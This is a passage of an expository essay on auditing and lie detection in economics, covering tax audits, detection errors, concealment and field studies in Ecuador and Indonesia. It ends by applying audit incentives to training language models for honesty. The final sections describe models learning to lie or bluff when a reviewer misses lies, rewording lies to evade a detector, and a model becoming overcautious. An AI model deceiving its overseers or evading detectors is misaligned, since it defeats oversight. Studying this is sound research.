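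The argument assumes that anyone can report anything. If an agent's true situation limits what he can get away with claiming, the principle may fail, as Green and Laffont showed in 1986. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) gives a short counterexample, which can be illustrated with language certificates. Applicants for a job are beginners, competent speakers or experts, and anyone can cram enough to pass as one level better than he is, but not two. The employer wants everyone except the beginners. If it accepts the competent certificate, beginners will cram for it and get in. If it accepts only the expert certificate, competent speakers will cram for it and beginners will fail, so the employer will get exactly the people it wants. But this relies on competent speakers passing as experts, and no scheme in which everyone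 presents the certificate for his true level can achieve the same result.

Zhang and colleagues state that, in their setting, the principle holds if and only if possible misreports are *transitive*, meaning that if A can pass as B and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C. Without this condition, finding the best scheme is NP-hard even when there are only two outcomes and everyone prefers the same one, so no known method can do it efficiently in every large case.

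Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, regard the failure of the revelation principle as only apparent. In the certificate example, claiming a level and passing its test are a single act. If the employer separates them, it can ask applicants for their level and give the expert test to those who say "competent". Competent speakers then tell the truth and get in, while beginners who claim to be competent fail. In Ball and Kattwinkel's model, the designer chooses a test after hearing the report, and the revelation principle holds. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, restores the principle in a similar way, by counting the evidence that agents provide as part of the outcome.

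But an employer can't always choose its tests. If it has to rely on certificates from an outside body, it is back in the situation Green and Laffont described, and its best plan may still depend on people overstating their level.

*Mechanism Design* (Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues, 2012) moved from checks that always or never stop a given lie to checks that stop it with some probability. According to Ball and Kattwinkel, that paper allowed punishments of any severity, so any chance of detection is enough to deter a lie. Ball and Kattwinkel limit the punishment to leaving with nothing, so deterrence also depends on how likely the test is to catch the lie.

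They also work out when the employer can simply give each applicant the test for the level he claims. Suppose everyone is sure to pass the test for his own level. Then the chance that a beginner passes the expert test must be at least the chance that he passes the competent test multiplied by the chance that a competent speaker passes the expert test. If both of those chances are 50%, beginners must pass the expert test at least 25% of the time. If they pass it only 5% of the time, the condition fails. A competent speaker is then ten times as likely as a beginner to pass the expert test, but only twice as likely to pass the competent test, so the employer may do better to give competent speakers the expert test.

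Costly audits also need their own version of the principle. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that the usual version does not cover games with verification. They had to prove that they could restrict attention to truthful schemes, as did Erlanson and Kleiner.

### Why the checker would rather skip the audit

When the baker reports earnings of 40, the bank can be confident that he is telling the truth, because the contract has made lying pointless. The accountant would charge 10 only to confirm the 40, so once the report is in, the bank would be better off taking the 40 and skipping the audit. But if bakers expect the bank to do that, all of them will report 40.

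Every scheme described so far has this problem. The government knows that the mayor's winning claim is true, and the teacher knows that her students have marked themselves honestly. Auditing honest reports wastes money, but without audits people would lie. The schemes therefore work only with *commitment*, the checker's ability to bind itself in advance to audits it would later rather skip. Erlanson and Kleiner mention later work by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman in which commitment is not an issue because the agents supply the evidence, but they add that this result does not carry over to costly verification.

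Without commitment, the tax office from the earlier example decides whether to audit each return after receiving it. Here g is 100 and L is 500. An audit costs the office 20, and the office recovers 200 from each liar it catches, which is the 100 in unpaid tax plus 100 of the fine. It gains nothing from the rest of the liar's loss.

There is no stable outcome in which everyone is honest, because the office would stop auditing. Nor is there one in which everyone lies, because the office would audit every return and lying would not pay. The two sides settle in between, where neither gains by changing its behaviour:

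- Taxpayers are indifferent between lying and honesty when p × 500 = 100, so the office audits 20% of returns.
- The office is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the share of liars × 200 = 20, so 10% of taxpayers lie.

The taxpayers' gains and losses determine how often the office audits, and the office's costs and recoveries determine how many taxpayers lie. If L rises to 1,000 and the extra loss is a suspended licence, which brings the office no money, fewer people lie at first. The inspectors then find too few lies to cover their costs, so the office audits less and lying rises again. This stops when the office audits 10% of returns and the share of taxpayers who lie is back at 10%.

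| Loss if caught (L) | Audit rate | Share who lie without commitment | Office's loss per return with commitment | Office's loss per return without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 10% | 4 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 2 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 0.20 | 10 |

If the office can commit to its audit plan, it loses only the cost of the audits, which heavier penalties reduce. If it can't, the audits bring in just enough to cover their cost, and the office loses the tax that 10% of people do not pay, a loss that heavier penalties do not reduce.

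The result doesn't depend on indifferent people lying in exactly the right proportion. If taxpayers differ in how much they would gain by lying, the 10% with the most to gain lie and the rest are honest. A higher L still lowers the audit rate and leaves the share of liars at 10%.

The share of liars does depend on who receives the penalty. If the office recovers 400 from each caught liar instead of 200, auditing is worthwhile even when fewer people lie, and the share of liars falls to 5%. Halving the cost of an audit has the same effect. So an office that can't commit to audits should look for cheaper ones, or keep more of the fines, before it asks for harsher penalties. Neither change will eliminate lying, because the office would have no reason to audit if nobody lied, and people would then start lying again.

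To eliminate it, someone has to audit even when there is nothing to find. A legislature can fix the audit rate by law and give the office a budget that it can spend only on audits. An outside body can draw the returns to audit, so that the office cannot quietly skip them. In the Gujarat experiment, the engineers repeated readings chosen at random, so they did not need to suspect a reading was false before checking it. A developer training a language model can write the audit rate into the code that computes the reward.

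## Allowing for errors in the check

A tax office that has committed to auditing can still make mistakes in the audit. An inspector may overlook a plumber's cash jobs, or mistake a loan from the plumber's brother for undeclared income. The two rates used for lie detectors can also describe these mistakes. An audit detects a false return with probability τ and wrongly flags a truthful one as false with probability φ.

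Suppose that anyone the inspector condemns loses L, guilty or not. With g at 100 and L at 500, an honest plumber whom the inspector misjudges pays 100 in tax that he doesn't owe and a fine of 400. Lying now brings g − pτL on average. Telling the truth brings −pφL, because honest people also run a risk. The plumber does at least as well by telling the truth when

p(τ − φ)L ≥ g.

If the office audits 25% of returns and never errs, lying costs the taxpayer 125 on average and gains him 100, so he declares everything. If τ is 0.9 and φ is 0.2, lying adds only 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.2) × 500 = 87.5 to his expected loss, which is less than the 100 he gains, so he lies. To deter him, the office has to raise the audit rate to about 29%.

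| Lies exposed (τ) | Truthful returns condemned (φ) | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 90% | 0% | 22.2% |
| 100% | 10% | 22.2% |
| 90% | 20% | 28.6% |
| 60% | 40% | 100% |

Condemning one honest return in ten weakens deterrence as much as missing one lie in ten, because both errors reduce the extra risk of lying by the same amount. If φ is as high as τ, no penalty can deter lying, since people run the same risk whatever they report.

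This result goes back to Png (1986), who studied courts that sometimes convict the innocent and acquit the guilty. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) illustrate it in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* with a $50 fine and a 50% chance of conviction. An offender expects to pay $25, so people offend if they would gain more than that. If innocent people face a 10% chance of conviction, obeying the law costs them $5 on average, so anyone who would gain more than $20 offends.

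### When the two errors are not equally harmful

The equality holds for risk-neutral people, who care only about averages. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) shows that false convictions do more damage when people are risk-averse. An honest person has less money than a successful liar, so losing the same sum hurts him more. Take the risk-averse plumber from the earlier example, with L at 1,000. If audits miss 30% of lies but never condemn an honest person, the office must audit 9.5% of returns. If audits catch every lie but condemn 30% of honest people, it must audit 11.3%. For a risk-neutral plumber, it would have to audit 14.3% in both cases.

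Rizzolli and Stanca also ran two laboratory experiments in which participants could steal from one another and knew the chances of a false conviction and of a false acquittal. Both errors led to more theft, and false convictions had the larger effect. The difference disappeared when the experimenters held constant the expected gain from stealing, adjusted for risk aversion, so they found no sign that people also steal in protest at unjust punishment.

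The condition also assumes that honest people face the check as often as liars do. *The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence*, a working paper, objects that courts are generally less likely to hear a case against someone who has obeyed the law, so errors against the innocent matter less. A tax office can create this difference by auditing low returns more often. Suppose it audits 25% of low returns and 5% of high ones, with τ at 0.9 and φ at 0.2. If the plumber hides income, he moves from the high group to the low group, and his expected loss rises from 5 to 112.5. The increase of 107.5 exceeds his gain of 100, so the inaccurate check now deters him, although it failed to when all returns faced a 25% audit rate.

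A separate dispute concerns mistaken identity. Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, argues that the risk of being convicted of someone else's crime gives nobody a reason to offend, because offenders run that risk too. Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that such errors do weaken deterrence, because the real culprit goes free whenever a court convicts the wrong person. The dispute matters little for reports, since a tax return names the person who filed it and the only doubt is whether it is true.

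Errors may make people too careful if they can choose how cautious to be. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error (Proofs)*, describes drivers who don't know exactly what speed a court will consider reasonable. Many will drive more slowly than they should to allow for the court's mistakes, at least if the court would hold them liable for all the harm in an accident. A plumber who fears a careless inspector might likewise give up a deduction to which he is entitled. The office would then have caused his return to be inaccurate in its own favour. Schwartz adds that there is hardly any evidence on how often courts err or how people respond.

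### What honest people pay

If a scheme stops everyone from lying, everyone it condemns is innocent. With τ at 0.9, φ at 0.2 and audits at 28.6%, an office that receives a million returns a year condemns about 57,000 honest taxpayers. A tribunal that knew this would want to acquit them all, but if taxpayers expected acquittals, they would start lying. The office therefore has to commit to auditing people and to punishing those who fail, even though it knows they are probably honest.

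Raising L doesn't reduce the average burden on honest people. If the office sets the audit rate just high enough to deter lying, an honest taxpayer loses

pφL = φg / (τ − φ)

on average, which is about 29 here whatever the penalty. With L at 10,000, the office condemns only about 2,900 people a year, but each of them loses 10,000. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a dictionary article, note that the possibility of error generally lowers the best penalty when people are risk-averse. They also point out that false convictions discourage people from useful activities. A plumber might stop taking cash jobs altogether because he doesn't trust the inspector to count them correctly.

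Accuracy reduces the burden, and Polinsky and Shavell conclude that it may be worth paying for. Suppose a second inspector re-examines every return that the first one condemns, clears all the honest taxpayers and never clears a liar. This reduces φ to zero and the required audit rate from 28.6% to 22.2%, which saves about 1.27 per return if each audit costs 20. When everyone is honest, the second inspector re-examines only 4.4% of returns, so he is worth hiring if each re-examination costs less than about 29, even if the office puts no value on sparing the innocent. In Cundy and Gleave's scheme, the trusted reviewer has this role, so a truthful answer that the detector flags takes up her time but need not reduce the model's reward.

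### When the only punishment is disbelief

Often nobody can fine a liar, and the most people can do is ignore what he said. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, find that a better detector can lead to more lying in such cases.

Suppose a dealer has 100 used cars, 30 sound and 70 faulty, and wants to sell them all. Buyers can't tell which cars are sound, and they buy a car only if they think it is at least 50% likely to be sound. Min and Ederer assume that the dealer can commit to a way of describing cars before he sees them, and that buyers know what it is. A large dealership might come close to this by publishing the grading rules its staff must follow. The commitment here is made by the potential liar rather than by the checker, as it was in the audit schemes.

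Without a detector, the dealer does best to describe all 30 sound cars and 30 of the faulty ones as sound, so he lies about 43% of the faulty cars. A buyer who hears "sound" knows there is exactly a 50% chance that the car is sound and buys it, so the dealer sells 60 cars.

Suppose buyers now have a detector that exposes 30% of lies and never flags a true description. If the dealer still lied about 30 cars, the detector would expose 9 of them. Of the cars he called sound without being contradicted, 30 would be sound and 21 faulty. His word would be more credible than it has to be to persuade buyers, so he can lie more. He lies about 43 of the faulty cars, or 61%, and the detector exposes 13. The other 30 go undetected, so he again sells 60 cars, half of them faulty.

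| Lies exposed (τ) | Faulty cars called sound | Sound cars called faulty | Cars sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 0% | 60 |
| 30% | 61% | 0% | 60 |
| 57% | 100% | 0% | 60 |
| 80% | 95% | 56% | 47 |

Up to a detection rate of about 57%, the detector doesn't help buyers. They buy as many faulty cars as before, and on average they do no better than if they had bought nothing. At 57% the dealer is already lying about every faulty car and can't lie more often, so any further improvement helps buyers and reduces his sales.

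Above that point, he also starts to call sound cars faulty. If the detector exposes such a lie, the buyer learns that the car is sound and buys it, so the dealer doesn't lose the sale. If the detector misses it, the lie makes "faulty" weaker evidence of a fault. At a detection rate of 80%, a car that he calls faulty is still 50% likely to be sound if the detector doesn't contradict him, so buyers take it. He sells 47 cars this way, compared with 44 if he called every car sound.

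The deterrence condition explains why the detector doesn't deter him. The dealer can't sell a faulty car if he describes it honestly or if the detector exposes his lie. Being caught loses him only the sale that the lie would have won, so L equals g, and only certain detection would deter him. A fine can deter him at a lower detection rate. Suppose he earns 100 per sale and pays 240 for each exposed lie. At a detection rate of 30%, a lie about a faulty car earns him at most 70 on average and costs him 72 in fines, so he stops telling such lies. Min and Ederer acknowledge that their sender doesn't mind being caught, and that a sender who did would have a reason to lie less.

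### How far the result extends

Min and Ederer also consider a sender whose commitment binds only some of the time and who otherwise says whatever suits him. With the numbers above and a detection rate of 30%, the dealer can still sell 60 cars if his commitment binds at least 39% of the time.

With weaker commitment, a better detector can even hurt buyers. Suppose the dealer's commitment binds half the time. At a detection rate of 10%, buyers don't trust him when he says "sound". His best plan is to call sound cars faulty and hope the detector contradicts him. He sells 3 cars this way, all sound. At 20%, buyers find an uncontradicted "sound" just credible enough to buy. He then sells 60 cars, half of them faulty, and buyers lose the small benefit they had at 10%.

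Rare false alarms don't help buyers either. Suppose the detector catches 30% of false descriptions and also flags 5% of true ones. The dealer then sells 57 cars instead of 60, and half of them are still faulty.

A lie detector is useless if the dealer can be vague. Suppose he may say that a car "could be sound or faulty". He can then say this about the 30 sound cars and 30 of the faulty ones, and call the other 40 faulty. Buyers who know his policy will buy the 60 cars he described vaguely. He has told no lies, so even a perfect detector has nothing to flag. Cundy and Gleave's definition of deception wouldn't cover this either. Min and Ederer prove that the detector is equally useless when the truth can take three or more values, even if the sender has to name one of them.

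Donald Trump has been cited as a real example of lying that increased with scrutiny, because his rate of false claims as president rose while fact-checkers paid him more attention. One politician's record can't show that the scrutiny caused the increase. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) cites studies in which fact-checking reduced lying by politicians. Politicians caught lying may lose votes as well as credibility, so disbelief may not be their only punishment.

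### When the listener decides whether to check

Sadakane and Tam study a listener who hears a claim and then decides whether to pay to check it. Neither side can commit to anything. Economists call this kind of communication *cheap talk* because making a claim costs nothing and binds nobody.

Suppose an employer pays 60 consultants whatever it believes their work is worth. Thirty are worth 100, twenty are worth 50 and ten are worth nothing. In a simplified version of Sadakane and Tam's equilibrium, the ten worthless consultants claim to be worth 100 and the others tell the truth. The employer pays 75 for an unchecked claim of 100, because a quarter of such claims are false. It checks a third of the claims of 100 and none of the claims of 50.

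A liar gets 75 two-thirds of the time and nothing when the employer catches him, which averages 50. A consultant who is worth 50 can get that much by telling the truth, so he has no reason to lie. An employer who caught him lying would take him for one of the worthless consultants and pay him nothing. He would lose the 50 he could have had honestly as well as the extra 25 he hoped for, so L is 75 and g is 25. A one-in-three chance of a check is therefore enough to deter him, even without a fine. The worthless consultants do lie, because they have no honest income to lose.

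Their lies also give the listener a reason to keep checking, just as evaders' lies give a tax office that can't commit to audits a reason to audit. Sadakane and Tam show that checks can help the listener only if some people lie, checking is cheap enough, and the listener doesn't start with too high an opinion of the speakers. In their full model, where a speaker's worth can be anything within a range, speakers in the middle of that range make a vague but true claim that the listener never checks.

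In the listener's best equilibrium, the value of what it learns from checking exactly equals the cost of checking. Its whole net benefit therefore comes from people who report honestly because they might be checked. If the listener learns a great deal from its checks, too many people are probably lying to it.

It also matters that the check reveals only whether the claim is false. Suppose it revealed the consultant's true worth instead. A consultant worth 50 who claimed 100 would get 50 if the employer caught him and 75 otherwise, so he would lose nothing by lying. Sadakane and Tam find that no informative communication is possible with such a check, even though the listener learns more from each one. Revealing the truth is a disadvantage only where nobody can punish the lie itself. A tax office that discovers the plumber's true income can fine him.

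### Few false alarms or few missed lies

Lowering a detector's threshold raises both τ and φ. When caught liars pay a penalty, the threshold with the widest gap between τ and φ requires the fewest audits. Suppose the tax office can choose among three thresholds, with g at 100 and L at 500 as before.

| Lies flagged (τ) | Truthful reports flagged (φ) | Audit rate needed | Average loss to an honest taxpayer |
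|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 28.6% | 28.6 |
| 80% | 5% | 26.7% | 6.7 |
| 60% | 1% | 33.9% | 1.7 |

The middle threshold needs the fewest audits, although it misses twice as many lies as the one above it. An office that also cares about honest taxpayers might choose the bottom row and pay for the extra audits. These figures assume that the liar can't change τ by wording his lie differently.

Yang, Yao and Zhou (2025), in *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, ask how to design a detector when a listener uses its output to decide what to believe. In their model, a sender has either high or low quality, and a low-quality sender may claim to have high quality. When the detector catches few lies, making it more accurate leads him to lie more often, because a claim that gets past it becomes more persuasive. When it already catches many lies, making it more accurate leads him to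 lie less often.

Yang and colleagues find that the designer should always take the lowest false positive rate available for a given τ. Because some false alarms remain, the designer should also set τ below its highest possible value. With a better underlying classifier, the best detector may flag a smaller share of the lies, so that share is a poor measure of how well the designer has done.

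## Allowing for evasion

In practice the plumber can often reduce his chance of being caught, which so far we have treated as outside his control. He might keep a second set of books, or pay an accountant who knows which returns the office finds odd. Economists who study crime call such efforts *avoidance*, although in tax law that word usually means reducing a tax bill legally.

Let a be what he spends on concealing a lie, and p(a) the chance that the office catches him once he has spent it. Compared with telling the truth, lying brings him

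g − a − p(a)L

on average. He lies if this is positive for any a he could choose, including zero. It's therefore no longer enough for the office to deter a liar who takes no precautions.

Suppose g is 100, L is 500 and the office catches 25% of liars who take no precautions. A plain lie loses the plumber 25 on average, so the deterrence condition holds. But if he can spend 30 on false books that cut his chance of being caught to 2%, lying earns him 100 − 30 − 10 = 60 on average. L must reach 3,500 before lying stops paying, because 2% of 3,500 is the 70 he has left after buying the books.

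Auditing more returns may not help much. If the false books go undetected in 92% of inspections, an office that goes from auditing a quarter of returns to auditing all of them still catches the taxpayer only 8% of the time. He then expects to lose 40 in penalties, which leaves him 30 ahead.

### When heavier penalties buy concealment

The false books are worth buying once they save the plumber more than 30 in expected penalties, which happens when L passes about 130.

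| Loss if caught (L) | Average gain from a plain lie | Average gain from a lie with false books | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 68 | Lies without the books |
| 200 | 50 | 66 | Buys the books and lies |
| 500 | −25 | 60 | Buys the books and lies |
| 1,000 | −150 | 50 | Buys the books and lies |
| 3,500 | −775 | 0 | Has no reason to lie |

Before he buys the books, each 100 that the office adds to L costs him 25 on average. Afterwards it costs him only 2.

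If he can spend any amount on concealment, heavier penalties may do little except make him spend more on it. Suppose each 10 he spends halves his chance of being caught. When the office doubles L, his best response is to spend another 10, which brings his expected penalty back to where it was. With L at 500 he gains about 54 by lying, and each doubling reduces that gain by only 10. L must reach about 22,000 to deter him, compared with 400 if he couldn't conceal anything.

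Concealment matters less when it's expensive or doesn't work well. If spending 30 on the books lowered his chance of being caught only from 25% to 20%, an L of 400 would deter him just as it would without concealment, because the books would save him only 20 in expected penalties.

Avoidance also weakens Becker's case for rare, heavy penalties. A fine passes money to someone else, but the time and money spent on keeping false books are wasted. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, shows that because of these costs, the highest possible fine isn't necessarily best. This may not be true of prison sentences. Tabbach (2010), in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, finds that if prison is the only punishment, the longest possible sentence is still best, because people who avoid prison save the public the cost of keeping them there.

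Nussim and Tabbach (2009) find in *Deterrence and avoidance* that heavier penalties or stricter enforcement can even increase the number of offences. This could happen, for example, if the plumber pays once for concealment that covers many lies. Say he has ten cash jobs, and would gain 200 from hiding each of the three largest and 100 from hiding each of the others. For each job he hides, he has a 25% chance of losing L, unless he spends 1,000 on false books that reduce the chance to 2% for each job.

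When L is 500, his best option is to hide the three large jobs without buying the books, which earns him 225 on average. Buying the books and hiding all ten jobs would earn him 200. If the office raises L to 600, hiding the three large jobs earns him 150 and buying the books and hiding all ten earns him 180, so the heavier penalty leads him to hide ten jobs instead of three.

### Why a random audit leaves nothing to buy

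The false books work because they change what the inspector sees. If the office picks returns to audit at random and its audits always reveal the true income, p(a) is the same however much the plumber spends on concealment. That spending is then a waste of money, and with L at 500, auditing 20% of returns is again enough to deter him.

The tax office can still concentrate its audits on low figures, but selecting returns for missing receipts or suspiciously round numbers is riskier, because a taxpayer can easily fix those. A model can similarly reword a lie to escape a detector.

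Real audits rarely come close to this ideal. Inspectors make mistakes and examine only some of the ways a person can cheat, so a liar may not need to conceal anything if he can move the lie to a part of the report that nobody checks.

### Company tax returns in Ecuador

*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies what happened when Ecuador's tax authority began checking the revenue that companies declared. Companies pay tax on profit, which is revenue minus costs. The authority estimated a company's revenue from card sales, customs records and the purchases that its business customers reported. In 2011 and 2012 it emailed almost 8,000 notices to companies that had declared less than this estimate for 2008, 2009 or 2010, asking them to correct their returns.

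Most companies ignored the request. Between 11% and 19% in each round filed a corrected return. Some emails never arrived, but the threat was also weak, because the authority had to deliver the notice by hand before it could prosecute a company for not responding.

Companies that raised their declared revenue raised their declared costs almost as much. When the notice gave the authority's figure, they added 93 cents of revenue for each dollar of the discrepancy. Across all three rounds, they added 96 cents of costs for each dollar of new revenue. The sample notice in the paper is for a company that had declared $190,500 in revenue when the authority's records showed $255,300. At these average rates, it would have added about $60,000 in revenue and $58,000 in costs, so its taxable profit would have risen by only about $2,400. The notices brought in about $2 million in tax. If the companies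 that filed corrections had accepted the authority's figures and changed nothing else, they would have owed around $23 million more.

Carrillo and colleagues compared each company's returns before and after the notice, without a randomly chosen control group. This is reasonable because companies that got no notice hardly ever revised their old returns. The notices also concerned past years, so companies could change only what they reported, not what they had earned or spent.

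It's harder to tell how many of the new costs were fake, because some companies may have left out real costs the first time. The authority's staff looked for low profit rates when choosing whom to audit, so a company that hid revenue had a reason to hide costs too and look like a smaller business with a normal profit rate. For 2009 and 2010, 26% of all company returns showed lower costs than other parties' records did.

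Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the added costs were probably false. The additions closely matched the new revenue even when it was hundreds of thousands of dollars, and companies most often changed the line "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify. The authority would have needed full audits to separate real costs from invented ones, and the cheap comparison of records was supposed to replace those audits.

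### Village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran an experiment in 608 Javanese villages that were each about to build a road with public money. Normally a village project had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In randomly chosen subdistricts, villages learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

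To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. He combined this with surveys of local prices and wages to estimate what each road had cost, and compared that with what the village said it had spent. Some material is lost even in honest projects, so he used four test roads to allow for this.

Missing spending on the roads' main items was 27.7% in villages that were not promised an audit and 19.2% in villages that were. Olken's estimates of the reduction range from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the method, and he settles on about 8. Villages in both groups reported prices accurately and exaggerated quantities. A monitor can easily look up the price of gravel but would have to dig up the road to find out how much gravel it contains.

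The auditors checked the accounts and the construction, but not who got the jobs. About 30% of the households in Olken's survey had someone in paid work on the road. Compared with other villagers, relatives of village officials were about 8 percentage points more likely to have such work if the village faced an audit, and relatives of the project head were about 14 points more likely. Officials who could no longer safely take money may have given paid work to their families instead.

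Olken considers another explanation, that officials might have hired people they trusted because they wanted a better road. If so, villagers with many social ties should also have got more of the jobs, but he found no significant increase among them. He calls the evidence suggestive but not definitive.

Even if it was favouritism, shifting to unchecked behaviour seems to have undone much less of the improvement than it did in Ecuador. Olken estimates that the audits reduced theft by about $468 per village and cost about $335. The difference may lie in what the cheats could do instead. A company can cancel a dollar of revenue exactly by inventing a dollar of costs, but an official who gives a cousin a job gets a poor substitute for cash, since the cousin keeps the wages and probably has to do some work for them.

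The audits also left almost a fifth of the spending unexplained, although every audited village knew that auditors were coming. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly faults such as missing receipts, which don't prove theft. So even a guaranteed audit carried only a small chance of punishment. Village heads who faced re-election within two years had more to lose from bad publicity, and Olken estimates that in their villages the audits cut missing spending to about 6%.

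### What the designer can change

In the example with one hidden job, any of the following changes would remove the plumber's reason to lie if the other numbers stayed the same.

| What changes | Original value | Value that deters him |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if caught | 500 | 3,500 |
| Chance of catching a lie backed by false books | 2% | 14% |
| Cost of the false books | 30 | 90 |
| Gain from an uncaught lie | 100 | 40 |

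A designer who can't raise the penalty sevenfold has to work on the other three. One option is to check more of what people could lie about. In Ecuador, this would have meant examining costs as well as revenue. Since full audits are expensive, Carrillo and colleagues suggest it may be better to let companies deduct only costs that are easy to verify. A false entry under "Other Administrative Costs" would then be useless, but a company with real costs of that kind would pay too much tax.

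A new check can also weaken an old one. In some of Olken's villages, the researchers handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This reduced missing wages but not missing materials, perhaps because workers came to defend their own pay. It had little effect on the total. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, find that efforts to involve villagers had a large effect where no audit was planned, but no effect where one was planned. They argue that people stop monitoring officials when they expect an auditor to do it.

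The designer can also target the means of concealment. Tabbach and Nussim, in *Controlling Avoidance*, compare taxing or regulating these means in advance with punishing their use afterwards, and find that advance regulation, where feasible, reduces the incentive to use them. For example, a tax office might require tills that record every sale, which would make false books more expensive to produce. Such rules are hard to design because the office has to know in advance how people will hide things, and they also burden shopkeepers who have nothing to hide.

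Making checks unpredictable stops people from preparing for them. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, tested this in a randomised trial with Chilean vendors who were selling illegal fish, using mystery shoppers to find out what was really on sale. Inspections worked less well when they followed a predictable schedule. They also worked less well when they were very frequent, because frequent visits gave vendors more chances to learn the inspectors' routine. The Cato Institute's summary of the trial, also titled *Slippery Fish*, adds that frequently visited vendors hid and froze more of the illegal fish. An office that raises its audit rate may therefore also teach people how to get through an audit.

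Choosing returns at random wastes most audits on honest people. If 2% of returns are false, the office audits 49 honest people for every liar. It can also audit returns that look suspicious, and use the random audits to estimate how many lies it misses that way.

People can't prepare for a check they don't know about either. Olken's villagers didn't hear about the engineers' survey until the engineers arrived, so it measures theft more reliably than a check they could have planned for. But a check can't deter people who don't know about it. Theft fell because the villages had been told to expect audits.

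Ecuador's notices show a similar conflict. The notices about 2008 didn't include the authority's revenue figure, and companies that raised their reported revenue added only 36 cents per dollar of discrepancy, compared with 93 cents in the later rounds, apparently because they underestimated how much the authority knew. But giving the figure also told companies how much they needed to admit. More than a third of those that filed corrections in the later rounds declared exactly that amount, although it left out most cash sales and was probably below their true revenue. An authority could instead announce that it holds records, without saying what is in them, and that it will punish any shortfall. That works only if people believe the threat, and each person the authority punishes learns something about its methods.

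Reducing the gain from lying avoids this contest between checking and concealment. Nussim and Tabbach find that better legal alternatives to crime reduce both crime and avoidance, because people with less reason to offend also have less reason to pay for concealment. In Gujarat, random assignment and central pay reduced the auditors' gain from lying. In Chile, the researchers also ran an information campaign aimed at fish buyers, which presumably made illegal fish harder to sell. In an earlier version of their paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) report that the campaign had two-thirds of the effect of the best inspection scheme and was almost as cost-effective. The government chose to expand the campaign because it was easier to run.

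Often, though, the gain from lying comes from a reward that serves another purpose. A company may pay its chief executive according to the profits she reports, to give her a reason to increase them. With a fixed salary she would have no reason to exaggerate the profits, but also less reason to work for them. *Optimal contract under moral hazard with soft information* (Roger, 2012) models this conflict when only the manager sees the results and audits sometimes miss a lie. The more strongly her pay depends on what she reports, the more accurate the audits have to be. In this model, the best contract never produces complete honesty. If the manager reports truthfully at all, she does so after good results and exaggerates after bad ones, when she has the most to gain and the least to lose by lying.

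## Turning an audit scheme into a training reward

A developer who wants honest answers from the app's assistant can copy almost every part of the tax office's scheme, replacing taxes and fines with rewards.

| Tax office | Training a language model |
|---|---|
| Report | The model's answer |
| Audit | A label from a trusted reviewer who reads the log |
| Gain from lying (g) | The extra reward that an unaudited lie earns over a truthful answer |
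| Loss if caught (L) | The difference in reward between an unaudited lie and an audited one |
| Commitment | Reward code that runs as written |

Cundy and Gleave assign a reward of 2 to a lie that escapes review, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a lie that the reviewer catches. So g is 1 and L is 3, and the deterrence condition requires the reviewer to catch at least one lie in three.

A developer training a model avoids some of the tax office's difficulties. The model has no savings to exhaust, so the developer can change the penalty from −1 to −1,000 by editing one number. This makes Becker's rare, heavy penalties look even more attractive than they did for taxpayers. Commitment is easier too, since the code will apply the penalty in any round that calls for it, even after weeks without a lie. The developer still has to pay the reviewers, though, and may be tempted to cut their hours once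 they stop finding lies.

### Learning only from penalties received

A taxpayer who reads that the tax office audits 1% of returns and fines each liar it catches 10,000 can work out his average loss before he lies. In the Danish experiment, a letter threatening an audit was enough to change what people declared. A developer could describe the audits in the model's prompt, and a capable model might take this into account. But the training algorithm uses only the rewards for answers the policy has written.

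Suppose g is 1, L is 100 and the reviewer audits 1% of answers, so that lying breaks even. If the policy writes eight answers to a question and four are lies, the reviewer has a 96% chance of auditing none of the four, and the update then makes all of them more likely. The policy has to write about 69 lies for the reviewer to have an even chance of catching at least one. Over a long enough run, the rare penalties would balance the frequent gains if each penalty counted in full, but in a short run the policy may learn to lie habitually before the first penalty arrives.

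A lie that the policy never tries earns no penalty. Penalties for similar lies may still suppress it, because an update on one question changes the answers to others. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) measured this spillover in *Honesty Is a Race*, using small models that judged whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. At the start of training, an update on one of two kinds of puzzle shifted the model's verdicts on both kinds about equally.

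Spillover can also do harm. In a second task, the models judged whether computer programs were correct. When Bottman and Oblomkov set the reward for exposing a buggy program at three times the break-even amount, one model became too cautious and went from accepting 80% of correct programs to accepting 45%.

The policy also needs to keep giving some honest answers, because GRPO learns by comparing answers within a group. The push towards or away from honesty on a question is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the chance of an honest answer, so it is about 25 times weaker when h is 1% than when h is 50%. If all eight answers in a group are lies, there is no honest answer to reinforce, however large the penalty.

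### A race between honesty and bluffing

In the logic task, the policy could always collect a fixed reward by claiming without proof that the conclusion followed. When it didn't follow, this claim was a bluff. To be rewarded for the honest answer, the policy had to list everything that did follow, and a program checked the list. One of the models produced an acceptable list 77% of the time before training. Bottman and Oblomkov set the rewards so that honesty earned 95% as much as bluffing on average, which should have given the policy a slight incentive to bluff.

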